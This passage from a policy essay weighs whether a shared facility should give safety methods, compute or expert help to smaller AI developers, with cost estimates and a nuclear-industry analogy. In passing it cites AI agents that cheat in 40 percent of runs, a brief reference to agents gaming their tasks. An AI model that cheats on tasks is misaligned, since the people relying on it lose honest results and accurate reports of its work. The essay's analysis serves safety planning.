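The history of AI gives some support to the objection that cheaper safety methods could help companies behind the leaders advance faster. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems on human judgements of their behaviour, partly as safety research. OpenAI later used the technique to turn a language model into ChatGPT, and competitors used it to build rival chatbots. The training taught models to refuse harmful requests and also made them much better products. In 2023 a Stanford team published a simpler version, direct preference optimisation, which put this kind of training within reach of small developers.

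Followers can gain from capability spillover, or from spending the money they save on capability research.

The savings are probably small. Suppose a follower with a $100 million research budget had planned to spend $2 million developing a safety method and now gets it free. If it moved that money to capability research, that research would grow by about 2 percent. In Gan's model, progress grows with the square root of research compute, so the follower would progress about 1 percent faster. Over six months, it would gain less than two days on the leader.

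Many followers have no safety budget to cut. Four of the nine companies in the safety index had not published a framework. For a developer that does very little safety work, adopting a method is a new expense, and the money may come out of research. If it does, adopting the method would slow the developer down slightly.

Safety methods that improve the product are a bigger worry. A follower that learned how to cut its agent's cheating rate from 40 to 5 percent could sell a much better product, raise more money and buy more chips. If it caught up with the leading labs, the race would become more crowded and, in Gan's model, more dangerous.

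Holding such a method back would leave the follower's agents cheating in 40 percent of runs. Open-weight developers already match the frontier's hacking skills within four to seven months, so without the method they would probably reach dangerous capabilities only a little later, and with worse safeguards. For most methods, withholding therefore seems more dangerous than sharing. The exception would be a technique that greatly speeds up training but makes models only a little safer, which a facility should treat as capability research.

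Some safety work does almost nothing to help trailing developers build more capable models. Examples include tests for biological misuse, filters that block dangerous requests, and instructions for keeping refusals intact during distillation. A shared facility could release these immediately and review training methods more carefully before release.

### Methods, chips or people

A facility that wants more small developers to adopt its methods could publish more of those methods, give away compute or lend experts. The earlier example, in which a company gained $700,000 a year from a method that cost it $833,000, shows how these options compare.

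Publishing another method doesn't help this company if the method costs just as much to adopt. The facility could spend $1 million on compute for ten such companies, or $100,000 each. Spread over three years, this would lower each company's yearly cost to $800,000, which is still more than the method is worth to it. The company might also use the chips to make its model more capable instead of safer, since they work equally well for both.

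The same $1 million would pay for about 6,700 hours of a researcher's time at $150 an hour, or roughly three people for a year. They could spend that year helping ten companies that build on the same open-weight model. If this cut each company's adaptation cost from $1 million to $400,000, its yearly cost would fall to about $633,000, and all ten would adopt the method. The saving is an assumption, and it would be much smaller if every company used a different model. But the example shows why expert help can achieve more than the same spending on compute when adaptation is the main obstacle.

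After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US nuclear operators set up an institute that sends experienced teams to inspect its members' plants and shares what they learn. An accident at any plant threatened the whole industry's future, so large operators had good reason to help small ones. Frontier labs might have a similar reason to help smaller developers, since a disaster caused by a start-up's model could bring strict rules for everyone.

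The labs would find it harder to lend people than chips, because experienced safety researchers are scarcer. An engineer on loan to a competitor might also reveal how the lab trains its models. The facility could hire its own experts, but only from the same small group. AI agents like Chen and colleagues' may do some of the work, since adapting a published method should often be easier than inventing one. Someone would still have to check that the safeguard worked on the start-up's own model.

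Compute helps more with running costs, particularly for safeguards that need a second model. A facility could run a filter on its own chips and let small developers send requests through it, which would spare them most of the 5 percent. But their customers' data would then pass through a body funded by the biggest labs, so many start-ups would refuse. They would be more likely to accept a small filter they could download and run themselves, even if it caught somewhat less.
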